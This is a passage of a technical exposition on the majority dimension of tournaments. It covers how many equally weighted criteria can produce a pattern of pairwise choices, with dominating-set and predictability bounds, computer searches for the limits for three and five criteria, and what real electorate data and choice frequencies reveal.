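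For any two of these seven options, a third beats both, so no two options form a dominating set. Option 2 beats 0 and 1, option 4 beats 0 and 2, and option 4 also beats 0 and 3. Rotating the circle gives the other pairs. Yet three criteria are enough to produce this tournament, with the rankings 6543210, 2053164 and 1403625.

Alon and colleagues proved that tournaments from three criteria never need a dominating set of more than three options. Their proof starts by going down the third ranking to find the lowest option *c* such that some option *d*, which is either *c* or an option below it, beats everything above *c*. If *c* is at the top of that ranking, it beats every other option. Otherwise, let U be the options above *c* in the third ranking, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the members of U that stand highest in the first and second rankings. Four options then dominate all the rest:

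- *d* beats every member of U.
- *c* beats any other option that beats all of U. If such an option also beat *c*, the search would have continued to an option below *c*.
- *u*₁ or *u*₂ beats each remaining option. Such an option is below both in the third ranking, so it could beat both only by standing above both in the first two rankings. It would then stand above all of U in those rankings and beat all of U.

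One of these four is unnecessary. Since *d* beats every option in U despite its low place in the third ranking, it is above all of U in the other two. Unless *c* and *d* are the same option, *c* beats *d*, so *c* is above *d* in at least one of those two rankings. Suppose it is above *d* in the second. Then *c* is also above *u*₂ there, and it beats every remaining option that is below *u*₂ in that ranking. The other remaining options lose to *u*₁, so *c*, *d* and *u*₁ are enough.

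The Paley tournament on 19 options fails this test. Only options 5, 6, 7 and 17 beat both 0 and 1. Every option in the tournament, including these four, loses to at least one of them, so any three options that include 0 and 1 all lose to some fourth option. The same holds for any other three, because adding a number to every label or multiplying every label by a square leaves the results unchanged, and these operations can turn any preference into any other. No three options form a dominating set, so the tournament needs at least five criteria. Bachmeier and colleagues found by computer that five are enough.

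The test needs many options. Suppose every group of t options loses to a common option. Some option *x* loses to at most half of the others. Any t−1 of the options that beat *x*, together with *x*, lose to a common option, which therefore also beats *x*. So the options that beat *x* satisfy the same condition for groups of t−1. Raising t by one therefore at least doubles the number of options required, from 3 to 7 to 15 and so on. Ruling out three criteria in this way takes at least 15 options, and ruling out five with the limit of 12 takes at least 8,191.

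The limits of 12 and 44 come from Fidler's *A recurrence for bounds on dominating sets in k-majority tournaments* (2011). The limit of 12 may be too high, since the worst case that Alon and colleagues constructed for five criteria needs only four options. Bachmeier and colleagues used the limit of 12 to show that five criteria cannot produce any Paley tournament on more than 603,979,776 options. For a long time, these were the smallest explicit examples of tournaments that five criteria cannot produce.

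### Why the limit does not depend on the number of options

For larger numbers of criteria, Alon and colleagues proved that a dominating set of order k log k is always enough. Their proof starts with a game in which two players each choose an option and the better option wins. Because the game is symmetrical, a player can choose at random in a way that wins or ties at least half the time against any option. If the player picks m options this way, the probability that none of them beats or equals a given option is at most 1 in 2^m. About log₂ n picks are therefore enough to dominate n options in any tournament.

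With k criteria, the number of draws need not grow with n. The m drawn options divide each ranking into m+1 intervals. Two options that fall in the same interval of every ranking have the same results against all the drawn options. The drawn options therefore have at most (m+1)^k types of other option to dominate. When m is a large enough multiple of k log k, 2^m is far greater than (m+1)^k. A theorem from statistical learning theory turns this comparison into a proof.

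The argument holds for any rule that decides each pair only by which criteria favour each option. The criteria can therefore have unequal weights, and the rule can be one of the recursive majorities from the previous section.

Alon and colleagues could show only that some tournaments from k criteria need a dominating set of order k/log k. *The maximum domination number of k-majority tournaments* (Ai and Yi, 2026) closed this gap by constructing tournaments that need a set of order k log k. Each option is a list of t entries, and an entry in one list can "hit" the corresponding entry in another. Four rankings for each position record these hits, and one more breaks ties, so the option that scores more hits wins. For any group of up to a small multiple of t log t options, some other option beats every member. Lists of only t entries are enough for this because one entry can hit several members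 at once.

If the smallest dominating set has d options, an observer can infer that the agent needs at least order d/log d criteria. The old bounds left open whether this lower bound could be raised to order d log d, and the new construction shows that it cannot.

If the smallest dominating set is large, some preferences must also have narrow majorities, however many criteria there are. Bourneuf, Charbit and Thomassé, in *A Dense Neighborhood Lemma* (2025), count an option as dominating another if at least a share 1/2 − ε of the criteria favour it. Under this definition, some group of order 1/ε² options always dominates the rest. If every winner has more than 1/2 + ε of the criteria behind it, the definition gives the same result as majority rule, so the tournament itself has a dominating set of that size.

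Even so, the test detects only a small part of what choices can reveal. The doubling argument shows that a tournament on a million options always has a dominating set of at most 19 options. Fidler's limits can therefore rule out five criteria but not seven, although counting shows that some tournament of this size needs about 27,000 criteria.

### Groups of options without a cycle

Every tournament on n options contains a cycle-free group of about log₂ n options, and Fiol started his construction from such a group. In a random tournament, the largest cycle-free group is rarely much more than twice that size. Milans, Schreiber and West (2011) showed in *Acyclic sets in k-majority tournaments* that tournaments produced by a small number of criteria always contain much larger cycle-free groups.

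Their proof for three criteria uses a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres. Given two rankings of n options, some set of at least √n options appears either in the same order in both rankings or in opposite orders. We can show this by giving each option two numbers, the length of the longest list ending with that option that both rankings put in the same order, and the length of the longest such list that they put in opposite orders. Of any two options, the one lower in the first ranking has a higher value for at least one of these numbers, so no two options have the same pair of values. If all the values were below √n, there would be fewer than n possible pairs.

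This applies to two of the three criteria. If they rank √n options in the same order, they outvote the third criterion on every pair of them. If they rank them in opposite orders, they cancel out and the third criterion decides. In both cases, the choices among those options follow a single ranking.

An agent with three criteria and 10,000 options always has a cycle-free group of at least 100 options. In a random tournament on 10,000 options, the chance of a cycle-free group of more than 27 is below 2 per cent. An agent whose largest cycle-free group has only 27 of the 10,000 options must have at least five criteria.

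The √n limit can at most double. Milans and colleagues place 100 options in a 10-by-10 grid. If two options share a row, the one in the lower-numbered column wins, and if they share a column, the one in the lower-numbered row wins. Otherwise, the option in the higher-numbered column wins. Three criteria produce these choices, and every group of more than 19 options contains a cycle.

For five criteria, the guaranteed size of a cycle-free group is n^(1/4). The first two criteria rank at least √n options in the same order or in opposite orders. If the orders are opposite, the other three criteria determine the majority, and the result for three criteria gives a cycle-free group of n^(1/4). If the orders are the same, either the other three all rank at least n^(1/4) of these options in the same order, or there are at least that many among which the three never all rank one option above another.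 In the second case, for every pair, at least one of the three ranks the options the same way as the first two, which makes a majority.

Milans and colleagues' guarantee falls quickly as the number of criteria grows, reaching n^(1/27) for seven. Shapira and Yuster (2026), in *On Ramsey Properties of k-Majority Tournaments*, raised this to n^(1/7), and to at least about n^(1/k) for k criteria. A simple version of their method divides the first ranking in the middle, with group A above and group B below, and then divides the second ranking in the middle. Either at least half of A is in the top half of the second ranking and at least half of B is in the bottom half, or the reverse. The method keeps those halves of A and B, discards the other options and moves to the next ranking.

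After k rankings, each group still has about n/2^k options, and every criterion ranks one whole group above the other. So every option in one group beats every option in the other, whatever the criteria's weights. Each repetition of the process within the groups doubles their number and divides their size by 2^k. When each group has a single option, about n^(1/k) options remain, with no cycle among them.

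These guarantees are useful only for very long lists of options. For five criteria and ten million options, the guaranteed size of a cycle-free group is at least 57, while a random tournament almost never has one larger than 47. For seven criteria, the guaranteed size exceeds what one would expect in a random tournament only when there are at least about 10¹⁴ options.

### Predictability as a game

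Shepardson and Tovey introduced predictability in *Smallest tournaments not realizable by 2/3-majority voting* (2009). As Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan describe it, Alice picks one of the agent's preferences and Bob, without knowing which, picks a ranking of all the options. Bob wins if his ranking agrees with the preference. Both may choose at random, and the tournament's predictability is the highest probability of winning that Bob can guarantee.

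This is equivalent to the definition in terms of criteria. If each preference has the support of at least 60 per cent of the criteria in some profile, Bob can draw a criterion at random from that profile and use its ranking, and he will win at least 60 per cent of the time, whatever Alice picks. Conversely, a profile that contains each ranking in proportion to its probability in Bob's best strategy makes the lowest support for any preference as high as possible. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, Alice can also pick preferences at random, with suitable probabilities, so that Bob wins no more often than his best strategy guarantees.

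If a tournament has a cycle, its predictability is at most 2/3. Such a tournament contains a three-cycle, and Alice can pick each of its three preferences with equal probability. Bob's ranking agrees with at most two of them, so he wins at most two thirds of the time. If the tournament is transitive, Bob wins every time by choosing its ranking. So no tournament has a predictability strictly between 2/3 and 1.

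A small number of criteria sets a lower limit on predictability. If an odd number k of equally weighted criteria produces the tournament, at least (k+1)/2 of them agree with each preference. Bob can therefore draw one of the k criteria at random and win with a probability of at least (k+1)/(2k). This minimum is 2/3 for three criteria, 3/5 for five and 4/7 for seven. Solving for k shows that a tournament with predictability p needs at least 1/(2p − 1) criteria.

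Paley tournaments are easy to test because all their preferences play the same role. It is therefore optimal for Alice to pick each with equal probability, and the predictability p is the largest share of preferences that a single ranking can match. With seven options, the best rankings match 14 of the 21 preferences, which is exactly the 2/3 that three criteria require. With 11 options, they match only 35 of 55, so p is 7/11. Since 1/(2p − 1) is then about 3.7, the tournament needs at least five criteria. The dominating-set test cannot show this because it needs at least 15 options.

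The limit is lower if the weights may be unequal. Any tie-free rule for five weighted criteria can be reproduced with at most nine equally weighted criteria, so every preference can have at least 5/9 of the support. A predictability below 5/9 therefore rules out five criteria of any weights, while a value between 5/9 and 3/5 rules out only five equally weighted criteria.

### High predictability does not guarantee few criteria

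Shepardson and Tovey asked whether the converse is also true, that is, whether a predictability of at least (k+1)/2k guarantees that k criteria are enough. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan showed in 2026 that it does not.

The check for three criteria covered every tournament on up to ten options. There are about 9.7 million tournaments on ten options, counting those that differ only in the options' names as one, and about 2.8 million of them need more than three criteria. All but 1,013 of these have a predictability below 2/3. The other 1,013 reach 2/3 but still need five criteria, so the test misses about one in 2,800 of the ten-option tournaments it should detect. It misses none on nine or fewer options.

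The converse fails because Bob's best strategy may need more than k rankings. One of Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's examples has 11 options in a circle, each of which beats those one, two, three, four and six places ahead. Six criteria can produce every one of these preferences by a majority of four to two, which gives a predictability of 2/3. Two of the criteria rank the options by going round the circle in steps of one, starting from options 10 and 4. Two more go in steps of two, starting from 7 and 8, and the last two go in steps of three, starting from 2 and 3. Removing any one of the six leaves five criteria that produce the same tournament, with majorities of four to one or three to two. However, no three criteria can produce it, which Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan confirmed by three separate computations.

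Predictability above the required 0.6 does not guarantee that five criteria can produce a pattern. In the Paley tournament on 43 options, the best ranking matches 543 of the 903 preferences, a predictability of about 0.6013, but five criteria cannot produce the tournament.

The proof relies on this excess being so small. With five criteria, at least three would have to agree with each preference, which requires at least 2,709 agreements in total. No ranking can match more than 543 preferences, so five rankings can supply at most 2,715 agreements, only six more than required. At least two of the rankings must therefore each match 542 or 543 preferences.

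The three-cycles impose another condition. At most two of the five rankings can oppose each preference in a three-cycle, so the total for its three preferences is at most six. Each ranking must oppose at least one of the three, so two rankings cannot both oppose two preferences in the same three-cycle. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan searched more than 1.6 billion rankings that match at least 542 preferences and found no pair that satisfies this condition.

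Predictability measures how strongly some profile could back the preferences, not how many criteria such a profile needs. A value above the limit for k criteria therefore doesn't show whether k criteria are enough. The 23-option Paley tournament has a higher predictability of 7/11, but it has since been shown to also need more than five criteria.

### How large the majorities can be

Bernard Debord showed in 1987 that equally weighted criteria can produce a record of margins if and only if the margins are all even or all odd.

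Debord's condition allows margins of any size, but large margins may require so many criteria that each margin is a small fraction of the total. Alon proved in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* (2002) that every tournament on n options has a profile in which every margin is at least c/√n of the number of criteria, where c is a fixed positive constant. For almost all large tournaments, no profile can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

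The proof of the first part uses the game between Alice and Bob. Bob needs a ranking that agrees with slightly more than half of the preferences, however Alice spreads her choices over them. Alon divides the options at random into two groups and takes a random part of one. The wins and losses of an option in the other group against this part typically differ by about the square root of their number, as heads and tails do in a series of coin tosses. Bob can place the options that win more often above this part, or those that lose more often below it, and rank the rest at random. He then wins with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(16√n).

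For the second part, Alon uses the fact that in a random tournament even the best ranking agrees with at most 1/2 + c/√n of the preferences, where c is a constant. If every preference had the support of a larger fraction of the criteria than this, a criterion drawn at random would agree on average with more preferences than the best ranking does, which is impossible.

Alon's bound and the formula 1/(2p − 1) together imply that we can never prove from predictability that an agent choosing among n options has more than 8√n criteria. For a million options this limit is 8,000, but some tournament of that size needs about 27,000 criteria.

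High predictability does limit how many criteria are necessary. If a profile can produce the pattern with every margin at least a share r of the total, Alon shows that 4 ln n / r² criteria are enough for n options, because a random sample of that size from the profile is likely to preserve every majority. With a predictability of 2/3, r is 1/3, and about 249 criteria are enough for 1,000 options, while Fiol's construction uses up to 991. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan tentatively expect that five are always enough when predictability is 2/3, but nobody has proved this.

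### Three criteria in a three-cycle

If an agent has three equal criteria, every preference in a three-cycle has a two-to-one majority. As the first section showed, a three-cycle needs all six agreements that three rankings can supply. Each ranking must therefore agree with exactly two of the preferences and disagree with the third, which is different for each ranking.

A unanimous preference in a three-cycle rules out three equal criteria. With five, the margins in a three-cycle add up to at most 5, so at most one preference can have a four-to-one majority and none can be unanimous.

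The rule about dissenters can help even if the observer knows only the winners. In the earlier four-option tournament, 1 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, while 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2. Both three-cycles include the preference for 3 over 4, so the same criterion must dissent from it in both. If the criteria rank the options 2341, 1342 and 4123, the third criterion is that dissenter. The other two each dissent from one of the remaining preferences in each cycle.

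An observer can therefore try to give every preference that belongs to a three-cycle one of three colours, so that each three-cycle contains all three colours. If no such colouring exists, three criteria cannot have produced the choices. Finding one is inconclusive, because the dissents must also fit together into three complete rankings.

Criteria can be unanimous on a preference outside every three-cycle, such as 1 over 2 in this example, and sometimes they must be unanimous on at least one. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found 254 tournaments on nine options that three criteria can produce only if all three agree on at least one pair.

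## Exact limits for three and five criteria: 2009 to 2026

A tournament can pass the tests in the last section for a given number of criteria and still require more criteria. Researchers have had to check tournaments by computer to learn exactly which ones k equally weighted criteria can produce. They express the results as N(k), the smallest number of options on which some tournament cannot be produced by k criteria. An observer who wants to prove from winners alone that an agent has more than k criteria must test at least N(k) options. N(3) is 8, and N(5) is between 13 and 22. Because the majority dimension of a tournament is always odd, N(4) equals N(3) and N(6) equals N(5).

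### Three criteria and eight options

In 1990 Itzhak Gilboa asked for the smallest tournament with a predictability below 2/3, which three criteria cannot produce. His own example had 54 options. Shepardson and Tovey found an example with eight in 2009. The obstacle lies in 20 of its 28 preferences, which with suitable labels are:

| Option | Beats |
|---|---|
| *a* | *b*, *c*, *d* |
| *b* | *d*, *e*, *g* |
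| *c* | *d*, *f*, *g* |
| *d* | *e*, *f*, *h* |
| *e* | *a*, *c* |
| *f* | *a*, *b* |
| *g* | *a*, *h* |
| *h* | *b*, *c* |

No ranking agrees with more than 13 of these preferences, a maximum that *habcgdef* reaches, so three rankings have at most 39 agreements in total. A majority of three criteria is two, so producing all 20 preferences would take at least 40 agreements, and three criteria cannot do it. Unequal weights do not help, because three weighted criteria can produce only the tournaments that three equal ones can.

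The obstacle remains whichever option the agent prefers in each of the other eight pairs. So if 20 comparisons among eight options give these results, an observer can prove that the agent has more than three criteria.

Shepardson and Tovey also proved that every tournament on up to seven options has a predictability of at least 2/3. This left N(3) open, because high predictability does not guarantee that three criteria are enough. Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger determined N(3) by computer in *Realizing small tournaments through few permutations* (2013). They found three suitable rankings for every tournament on seven options. They also found 96 tournaments on eight options that need more than three criteria, and all 96 contain the 20 preferences in the table under some labelling of the options.

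### From 96 exceptions to 521 million

The share of tournaments beyond three criteria rises quickly with the number of options. Eggermont and colleagues counted those on eight and nine options, and Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan those on ten and 11:

| Options | Tournaments | Beyond three criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,880 | 96 | 1.4% |
| 9 | 191,536 | 17,674 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 9,733,056 | 2,830,464 | 29.1% |
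| 11 | 903,753,248 | 521,128,000 | 57.7% |

In these figures, tournaments that differ only in the options' names count as one. Counting every labelling separately would change the shares very little, because few tournaments of these sizes have any symmetry.

Most of the larger exceptions contain a smaller one. On nine options, 16,620 of the 17,674 exceptions contain the eight-option obstacle, and each of the other 1,054 contains at least one of 40 further obstacles. On ten options, only 25,861 exceptions contain no smaller tournament that three criteria cannot produce. A tournament on 11 options has 165 groups of eight, and if any of them is an obstacle, three criteria cannot produce the whole tournament.

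Five criteria can produce every tournament in the table. For the 521 million exceptions on 11 options, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found profiles in which every preference has a majority of three to two.

### How a computer finds the majority dimension

For three criteria, Brandt, Harrenstein and colleagues (2013), in *It Only Takes a Few*, reduced the problem to dividing the preferences into two sets. The first set holds the preferences on which two of the criteria agree, and the third criterion decides the rest. Three criteria can produce the tournament if and only if some division meets these conditions:

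- The first set is transitive.
- The second set has no cycles.
- Reversing some of the preferences in the second set (or none) can make it transitive.

Trying every division is slow. In tests by Bachmeier and colleagues, it took almost nine minutes on average for a tournament on eight options.

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's program completes the colouring test from the previous section in about 20 microseconds for a tournament on ten options. The test labels each preference with the number of the criterion that dissents from it, or 0 if all three agree. For each criterion, reversing the preferences labelled with its number must then give its ranking. A ranking has no cycles, and every tournament with a cycle contains a three-cycle, so the program only has to check groups of three options.

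As in the colouring test, a three-cycle must have three different dissenters. If *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *x* beats *z*, no criterion may dissent only from *x* over *z*, because it would then rank *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*. A criterion also cannot dissent from both of the other preferences while accepting *x* over *z*, because that would give the reverse cycle. Any numbering that meets these conditions yields three complete rankings.

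For larger numbers of criteria, Bachmeier and colleagues translated the question into a satisfiability (SAT) problem. A SAT solver searches for a way to set variables to true or false that meets every condition in a list. Here, each variable represents whether a given criterion ranks *a* above *b*. Some conditions ensure that each criterion is a ranking. For example, a criterion that ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* must rank *a* above *c*. Other conditions require a majority of the criteria to support each preference in the tournament.

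If the solver finds suitable values, they define a profile. If it proves that none exist, the tournament needs more criteria. Running it for one criterion, then three, then five, until it finds a profile, gives the majority dimension. For five criteria and 23 options, the formulas of Bachmeier and colleagues give 7,935 variables and about 71,000 conditions.

They also found a way to shorten some calculations. If all the options in a group have the same results against every option outside it, one can treat the group as a single option and analyse its internal preferences separately. The majority dimension of the whole tournament is the largest of the dimensions of its parts. The three blocks of options in the first section are examples of such groups.

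The solver took about 19 seconds on average for random tournaments on 23 options with five criteria. For the Paley tournament of the same size, it had found no answer after six weeks. A random tournament of this size tends to have many suitable profiles, and the solver has to find only one. The Paley tournament turned out to have none, so the solver would have had to rule out every possibility, including many that are equivalent because of the tournament's symmetry.

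Checking whether a given profile produces a tournament is easy, but finding such a profile may be hard. For two criteria, with ties allowed, there is a method whose running time grows only as a power of the number of options. Bachmeier and colleagues left open whether such a method exists for three criteria or any larger fixed number.

### Counting balanced tournaments

The earlier count of profiles shows that five criteria cannot produce every tournament on 41 options. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan lowered the number of options to 38 by counting only balanced tournaments, in which every option wins half of its comparisons or as close to half as possible.

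The restriction helps because four of the five rankings determine the tournament once the number of wins for each option is known. The four rankings settle every pair except those on which they split two to two, which the fifth decides. The lowest option in the fifth ranking loses all of its undecided pairs, so its settled wins must already equal its required total. One can therefore find an option that already has all its wins, award its undecided pairs to its opponents, remove it and repeat. Each step allows only one outcome, so at most one tournament fits the four rankings and the win totals.

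For any given set of win totals, five criteria can therefore produce at most as many tournaments as there are profiles of four criteria. On 39 options, there are fewer than 2⁶¹¹ such profiles but more than 2⁶²⁵ tournaments in which every option wins 19 pairs, so five criteria cannot produce all of these tournaments. A similar count for even numbers of options shows that five criteria also cannot produce every tournament on 38 options.

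The following table shows the number of options at which each count proves that some tournament is out of reach:

| Criteria | Counting all tournaments | Counting balanced tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 17 |
| 5 | 41 | 38 |
| 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 9 | 94 | 90 |
| 11 | 123 | 118 |
| 21 | 283 | 277 |

For three criteria, even the better count gives more than twice the true value of 8. Like the earlier counts, it does not produce an example, so at that stage the smallest explicit example for five criteria was still the Paley tournament on 43 options.

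### The search for N(5)

Eggermont and colleagues showed that five criteria can produce every tournament on nine options, and Bachmeier and colleagues extended this to ten. In 2026 Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan raised the figure to 12, so N(5) is at least 13. Both of their papers are preprints submitted to *Mathematical Social Sciences*.

There are about 154 billion tournaments on 12 options, too many to check individually. Each consists of a tournament on 11 options and one new option, which can have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of results against the others. The program took each tournament on 11 options, found five rankings that produce it, and tried the new option in every position in those rankings. One set of five rankings can settle many of the 2,048 cases. About one case in 200,000 needed a separate search, and five criteria were enough every time.

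For the upper limit, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan returned to the 23-option Paley tournament. Their search begins with five of the options, which five criteria can rank in 8,031 essentially different ways that give the right majorities. It then inserts the other 18 options into the five rankings one at a time, always choosing the option with the fewest possible positions, and backtracks when an option has none left.

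All of the tournament's preferences play the same role, so one can assume that some criterion's first and second choices are one of two particular pairs. This symmetry reduces the 8,031 starting points to 2,591. None of these led to a complete profile, so the tournament needs more than five criteria. The search took about 34 hours of processor time.

A faulty program could also miss a profile that exists. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan therefore divided the problem into 343,896 cases and gave each to a SAT solver, which produced a proof that the case was impossible. A separate program checked all these proofs and another proof that the cases cover every possibility. Only the symmetry arguments depend on human checking.

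Removing any option from the 23-option Paley tournament leaves one that five criteria can produce. In 36 other tournaments on 23 options, as in the Paley tournament, every option beats 11 others and any two options both beat exactly five others. Five criteria cannot produce any of these 36 either. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan removed one option from some of them and found eight tournaments on 22 options that five criteria also cannot produce. They obtained a ninth by reversing one preference. Two of the nine have machine-checked proofs, so the limit N(5) ≤ 22 does not depend on the search program alone.

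The most symmetric of the nine has options *x*₀ to *x*₁₀ and *y*₀ to *y*₁₀. Its preferences depend on the remainder when *j* − *i* is divided by 11:

- *xᵢ* beats *xⱼ* if the remainder is 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9.
- *yᵢ* beats *yⱼ* if the remainder is 2, 6, 7, 8 or 10.
- *xᵢ* beats *yⱼ* if the remainder is 2, 6, 7, 8 or 10, and otherwise *yⱼ* beats *xᵢ*.

Nobody knows whether five criteria also fail to produce some tournament on 13 to 21 options. In the first version of their paper, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan conjectured that N(5) was 23, but their own examples on 22 options later refuted this. They now ask whether it is 22. Five criteria could produce every tournament on 21 options that they managed to settle, but most of these were closely related to the known exceptions, and together they are a tiny, unrepresentative sample of the roughly 3 × 10⁴³ tournaments of that size.

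Margins can rule out five criteria with fewer options. Five criteria can produce the Paley tournament on 19 options, but only if at least one preference has a majority of four to one. An observer who learned that all 171 of its preferences had a margin of 1 could therefore conclude that there were at least seven criteria. Seven are enough to produce those margins.

### How many options an experiment needs

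An agent's choices between pairs of options can never prove that it has more than three criteria if there are seven or fewer options, or more than five if there are 12 or fewer. With 12 options, an experimenter could test all 66 pairs and still not be able to rule out five criteria. These limits also hold when the criteria may have unequal weights, because the experimenter would still have to rule out equal weights.

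Every known proof of more than five criteria uses at least 22 options, which form 231 pairs. In the symmetric example above, 230 comparisons are enough, because the observer can omit one of the same kind as *y*₁ over *x*₀. Reversing that preference gives Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's ninth tournament, which also requires more than five criteria.

These proofs assume that the criteria have equal weight. The searches did not cover unequal weights, for which the earlier count guarantees an exception only once there are 42 options.

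The agent must also happen to have the right preferences. Bachmeier and colleagues tested many random and real tournaments but could not show that any of them needed more than five criteria. An agent with dozens of criteria could easily make choices among 22 options that five criteria would explain. Adding nearly interchangeable options is unlikely to help, because a group of options with the same results against all other options counts as one option unless the preferences within the group need more criteria.

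Errors are a further problem. Reversing any single preference in the 23-option Paley tournament gives a tournament that five criteria can produce, so with one wrong answer among 253, the results no longer rule out five criteria. An agent that departs from its settled preference in one choice out of 100, independently each time, would complete all 253 comparisons without an error only about 8 per cent of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the more frequent answer would raise this to about 93 per cent.

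Another tournament on 23 options allows for one wrong answer. It consists of the symmetric 22-option example and one more option, which beats every *y* and loses to every *x*. Removing any one option leaves a tournament that five equally weighted criteria cannot produce. If one answer is wrong, the observer can discard either of the two options involved, and the answers about the other 22 still prove that the agent has more than five equally weighted criteria. The observer does not need to know which answer was wrong, because the full record cannot come from five criteria if part of it cannot.

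## What recorded choices of electorates, people and language models allow one to infer

An observer can count the voters in an election, unlike the criteria inside a single agent, and compare their number with the majority dimension of the result. The comparison shows how much of the true number one can infer from a record of winners.

### Real and simulated electorates

Bachmeier and colleagues computed majority dimensions for PrefLib, a public collection of recorded preferences about films, sushi, election candidates and other options. Each data set comes from 4 to 44,000 voters. Of the 354 tournaments it then contained, 294 were transitive, so a single voter could have produced each of them. Another 58 needed three voters, and one with 240 options needed five. For the remaining tournament, which had 242 options, the SAT solver could not determine the number within a day.

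A single voter could therefore have produced the same winners in 83 per cent of these tournaments, and five or fewer voters could have done so in every settled case.

Records with ties revealed slightly more. PrefLib also held 185 of these, and Bachmeier and colleagues could compute the dimension of 85 of them. The values went up to 8. A tie requires the same number of voters on each side, which is harder to arrange with few voters.

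Bachmeier and colleagues also simulated electorates of 51 voters. In one model, every ranking is equally likely for each voter. In another, the rankings cluster around a common one, and each pair on which a ranking departs from it makes that ranking 5 per cent less likely. A spatial model places voters and options at random on a plane, and each voter prefers the nearer options. For comparison, the researchers generated tournaments with no voters at all, in effect by tossing a coin for each pair. The table gives average majority dimensions over 30 samples:

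| Options | Random rankings | Clustered rankings | Spatial model | Coin tosses, no voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 1.60 | 3.13 |
| 15 | 3.27 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 5.00 |
| 21 | 4.47 | 3.00 | 2.87 | 5.00 |

No sample needed more than five voters, which is less than a tenth of the true number. With random rankings, the average number needed rises from 1.13 to 4.47 as options are added, although the actual number of voters stays at 51. The average is lower when the voters' rankings are more alike. A majority dimension therefore depends heavily on how many options the observer tests and how much the criteria disagree.

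The tournaments without voters had the highest averages, which supports the earlier warning about haphazard choices. With 15 or more options, every one of these tournaments needed five criteria.

### How often random criteria produce a cycle

How often an agent's choices form cycles is another possible clue to the number of criteria. Suppose each criterion ranks three options independently and at random. With three criteria, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle, as counted earlier, or 5.6 per cent. With five criteria, 540 of the 7,776 combinations do, or 6.9 per cent.

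As the number of criteria grows, the probability approaches a limit just below 8.8 per cent. To find it, consider the steps *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*. Of the six rankings, only *abc* supports both steps and only *cba* opposes both, while the other four support one and oppose the other. A random criterion's votes on the two steps therefore have a correlation of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The same holds for the other pairs of steps in the cycle. With very many criteria, the three margins follow a joint normal distribution with these correlations, and the probability that all three are positive is

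1/8 − 3 arcsin(1/3)/(4π) ≈ 0.0439.

The reverse cycle is equally likely, which gives a total of 0.0877.

The difference between 5.6 and 8.8 per cent is too small for an observer to infer much from one cycle. Suppose the observer initially considers three criteria and a very large number equally likely. Observing a cycle raises the probability of the large number from 50 to 61 per cent, while observing transitive choices lowers it from 50 to 49 per cent.

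Coin-tossing produces a cycle 25 per cent of the time, so a cycle is evidence for coin-tossing over both of these explanations. If the observer initially gave all three the same probability, one cycle would raise the probability of coin-tossing from 33 to 64 per cent. The simulations show the same difference in small samples. Their averages for three options imply that 2 of the 30 electorates with random rankings had a cycle, compared with 6 of the 30 coin-toss tournaments.

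With enough unrelated sets of three options, an observer could tell the explanations apart by how often cycles occur. At a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, distinguishing three criteria from very many would take about 700 sets, and distinguishing very many criteria from coin tosses would take about 50.

These figures depend on the criteria being independent. The rate of cycles reflects how the criteria relate to each other at least as much as how many there are. Three criteria can produce a cycle every time if they conflict systematically, as in May's descriptions of marriage partners, while even thousands may never produce one if they mostly agree.

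### What choice frequencies add

Choice frequencies can tell an observer more if the agent follows one criterion at a time. Suppose it draws one of its criteria at random for each choice. Since every ranking agrees with one or two steps of a three-cycle, the average number of agreements lies between 1 and 2. With p for the probability of a choice, this gives

1 ≤ p(*a* over *b*) + p(*b* over *c*) + p(*c* over *a*) ≤ 2.

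The upper limit is the triangle inequality from the first section in another form, because p(*c* over *a*) equals 1 − p(*a* over *c*).

For up to five options, some mixture of rankings fits the frequencies if and only if every set of three options satisfies this condition. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that larger sets require further conditions. For seven options, they check directly whether some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces the frequencies. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) gives an explicit solution for up to five options and an implicit one for up to seven.

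Frequencies can satisfy the condition even when the most frequent choices form a cycle. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the agent follows each step of the cycle 60 per cent of the time. The sum is 1.8, so a mixture of rankings can explain the choices. In fact, many different mixtures can. Here are three:

| Ranking | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Mixture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 40% | 20% | 26.7% |
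| *bca* | 20% | 40% | 26.7% |
| *cab* | 20% | 20% | 26.7% |
| *cba* | 20% | 0% | 6.7% |
| *acb* | 0% | 20% | 6.7% |
| *bac* | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The agent uses four rankings in two of these mixtures and six in the third, and its most frequent ranking can be *abc* or *bca*. No number of repetitions would reveal which mixture is correct.

The frequencies prove that there are at least four rankings. Only *abc*, *bca* and *cab* agree with two steps of the cycle, and they must together have 80 per cent of the weight because the three frequencies sum to 1.8. Any two of them share a step, which has a frequency of only 60 per cent, so the third must have at least 20 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent must go to rankings that agree with only one step.

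When the three frequencies add up to the limit of 2, only one mixture of rankings can produce them. The academic adviser of the first section followed each step two thirds of the time, so she must have used *abc*, *bca* and *cab* one third of the time each, and never *cba*, *acb* or *bac*. An observer who knew that she followed one ranking at a time could infer all three rankings and their shares from her frequencies.

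Carathéodory's theorem, a result in geometry, limits how many rankings an observer can prove an agent used from pairwise choice frequencies. Any frequencies for n options that fit a mixture of rankings also fit a mixture of at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings, which is four for three options and 22 for seven. With seven options, an observer could therefore never prove from these frequencies that an agent used more than 22 rankings, even if it used all 5,040.

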